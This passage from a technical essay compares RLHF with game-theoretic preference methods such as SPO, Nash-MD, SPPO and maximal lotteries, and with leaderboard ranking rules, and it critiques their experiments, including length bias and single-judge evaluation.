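The first population is the earlier example in which the Borda winner differs from the majority's favourite. Red's average win rate is 0.70 and blue's is 0.60. With almost 700 comparisons per pair, this gap is much larger than the sampling error, so RLHF chose red because of its higher average win rate, as the Borda theorem predicts. SPO chose the majority's favourite.

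Removing green reversed RLHF's choice but left SPO's unchanged. Everyone prefers red to green, so a maximal lottery never chooses green, and removing an option with zero probability does not affect the lottery. Adding other options can change it. In the running example, the lottery always chooses A when only A and B are available, but adding C cuts A's probability to one half. The experiment therefore shows that SPO's choice did not depend on an option everyone liked less than another, which is weaker than showing that it never depends on a third option.

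The result for the cycle is less convincing because the two training runs differed in several ways. SPO received a bonus for randomness, and the team made 10% of each batch an even sample of the three colours. The correct lottery for this population is also an even split, so the bonus alone could have pushed the policy towards it. Testing a population with an uneven lottery, like the one in the running example, would separate the two explanations. The bonus cannot explain why SPO chose blue in the other two tests, because it discourages giving one colour all the probability.

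SPO also had an easier task, because it read the win rates directly from the dataset while RLHF had to learn a reward model. SPO trained for 30 epochs with batches of 128, compared with 4 epochs and batches of 16 for RLHF's policy. Neither run had a KL penalty, and RLHF's complete collapse onto green in the cycle depends on its absence. The three rewards should have been nearly equal, so a moderate penalty would have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

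### Training on real text

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarisation, using a public dataset of human comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports that their preference model agreed with human ratings more often than a reward model did, and that Nash-MD outperformed their RLHF baseline. Calandriello and colleagues later found that online IPO also outperformed RLHF on this dataset. Both teams started from T5X-Large, a small Google language model, and used the larger PaLM 2 to judge the summaries.

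In the best-known benchmark result for SPPO, from 2024, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on its own answers, with PairRM as the preference model. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. A Snorkel AI model trained from the same starting point, with repeated DPO and the same preference model, scored 26.4%. A method without a game-based objective can therefore achieve most of SPPO's improvement, as long as it keeps collecting judgements of new answers.

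*RSPO*'s penalty for distance from the reference policy raised SPPO's corrected score by a further 6.9 points, to 35.4%. This gain is more than three times the gap between SPPO and repeated DPO. Comparing a carefully tuned game-based method with an untuned baseline could easily make the effect of tuning look like an advantage of the equilibrium.

Length can mislead as well. Without the correction, SPPO's win rate rose from 14.7% to 31.0%, which makes the improvement look about five points larger. Xu and colleagues provide evidence that such corrections matter. They measured how closely AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models matched the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena:

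| Ranking method | Rank correlation, uncorrected | Rank correlation, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Every model against one baseline | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| Every model against every other | 85.4% | 96.4% |

Correcting for this judge's preference for long answers improved the match by 11 to 14 points. Comparing every pair of models, so that results didn't depend on the choice of opponents, improved it by only 1 to 4.

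A more basic limitation is that these evaluations use one model as the judge, so there is no disagreement between people to settle. If the judge's preferences are consistent on a given prompt, one answer beats all the others, and RLHF and NLHF without a penalty both aim for that answer. GPT-4 Turbo was consistent on more than 91% of prompts in each of the comparisons by Xu and colleagues. A higher score from such a judge mainly shows that an algorithm is better at finding answers the judge likes, and is weak evidence that the algorithm is better at combining the preferences of people who disagree.

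To test the objective itself, researchers would need to give each method the same training comparisons and the same number of fresh answers, and tune its penalty separately. They would also need to use human judges who disagree with one another and compare policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy rather than at equal λ.

### Leaderboards

Developers face the same choice between rules when they compare finished models. A leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to votes repeats the first step of RLHF, but it scores models instead of responses. If all models face the same mix of opponents, the leaderboard ranks them by Borda count and has the same weaknesses as that rule. A model that beats every other model may not come first, and releasing a near-copy of one model can change the order of the others.

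Ranking models by their win rate against a single baseline is even more sensitive to the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results removes this dependence. The resulting ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, but Arena also uses a Bradley-Terry model, so the agreement cannot show that Bradley-Terry is the right rule.

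Different rules sometimes produce the same ranking. In *Game Arena*, Elo ratings, the Copeland rule and ranked pairs put the eight Werewolf players in the same order. Cycles are easier to find when the "voters" are conflicting measurements. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters to rank models on each subject in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. The paper describes cycles as widespread, though it counted a subject as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models.

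**Robust lotteries.** Khalaf and colleagues propose a version of the maximal lottery that protects groups of voters. Let M_k(p, y) be the expected margin of lottery p over model y among voters in group k. A robust lottery maximises

min over w and y of Σ_k w_k · M_k(p, y),

where the weights w may shift up to a share ρ of the population from some groups to others. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, it maximises the result for whichever group has the worst one. Its guaranteed win rate can be below 50%, because there may be no lottery that is unbeaten in every group.

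One experiment tested the robust lottery on 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the pooled votes had a clear winner and no cycle at the top. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 also gave some probability to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, larger values of ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The same happened with ethnic groups in HUMAINE, another dataset of human votes.

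The win rate was lower on held-out votes than on training votes, and increasing ρ from 0 to 1 also reduced this drop from about six points to two. The held-out fifth of the LMArena data contains only about 29 votes per pair of models on average, so chance probably explains part of the drop. A lottery over several models averages out some of that noise.

The data are even sparser within language groups. Khalaf and colleagues calculate how often two randomly chosen groups prefer different models, and report rates of 42% to 47% for the five most divisive pairs. These rates are close to 50%, the maximum if the groups form two camps, but they don't show how deep the disagreement is because they ignore the size of each majority. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, the rate is based on 54 votes in English and 32 in Polish, Russian and Chinese combined, of which only five are Chinese. The five pairs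 are also the most extreme of 253. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence that the groups differ.

NashEval, a method from Ma and colleagues, estimates a separate equilibrium for each prompt or task because the winner can differ between them. They tested it on ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, using preferences from three judges, each of them consistent. A second test compared five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. The table converts their main measure into the average win rate of a rival that uses the true preferences in each case to choose the best reply to the estimated equilibrium. An exact equilibrium would hold this rival to 50%.

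| Method | Uses the prompt or setting? | Rival's win rate, language models | Rival's win rate, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | Yes | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| Bradley-Terry with a correction for estimation errors | Yes | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Yes | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Maximal lottery | No | 71.2% | 55.3% |

For language models, the four methods were within about two percentage points of each other, and all were far from 50%. The ordinary maximal lottery did worst because it had to use the same probabilities for every prompt. In this comparison, using the prompt helped slightly more than replacing Bradley-Terry scores with a lottery.

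In Ma and colleagues' results, plain Bradley-Terry won 50.7% of comparisons with NashEval on the language models, although they write that NashEval also beat every competitor head to head. In simulations with known preferences, NashEval had no clear advantage over the corrected Bradley-Terry method with one voter, but it did better with three or five. This fits the theory, since one consistent voter cannot produce a cycle.

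### Utility for real users

These training runs and leaderboards measure wins, whereas the theoretical case for NLHF concerns average utility. Few studies have measured the utility that real users who disagree with each other get from each method. The coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues used real people's ratings, but it had only four options and involved no language model.

To compare the methods directly, researchers would train one policy with each method on the same people's comparisons, then ask other people from the same population to rate the answers on a common scale. If ratings from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the methods' average ratings differed by 0.02, researchers would need about 3,500 people per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would need fewer if each person rated answers from both policies.
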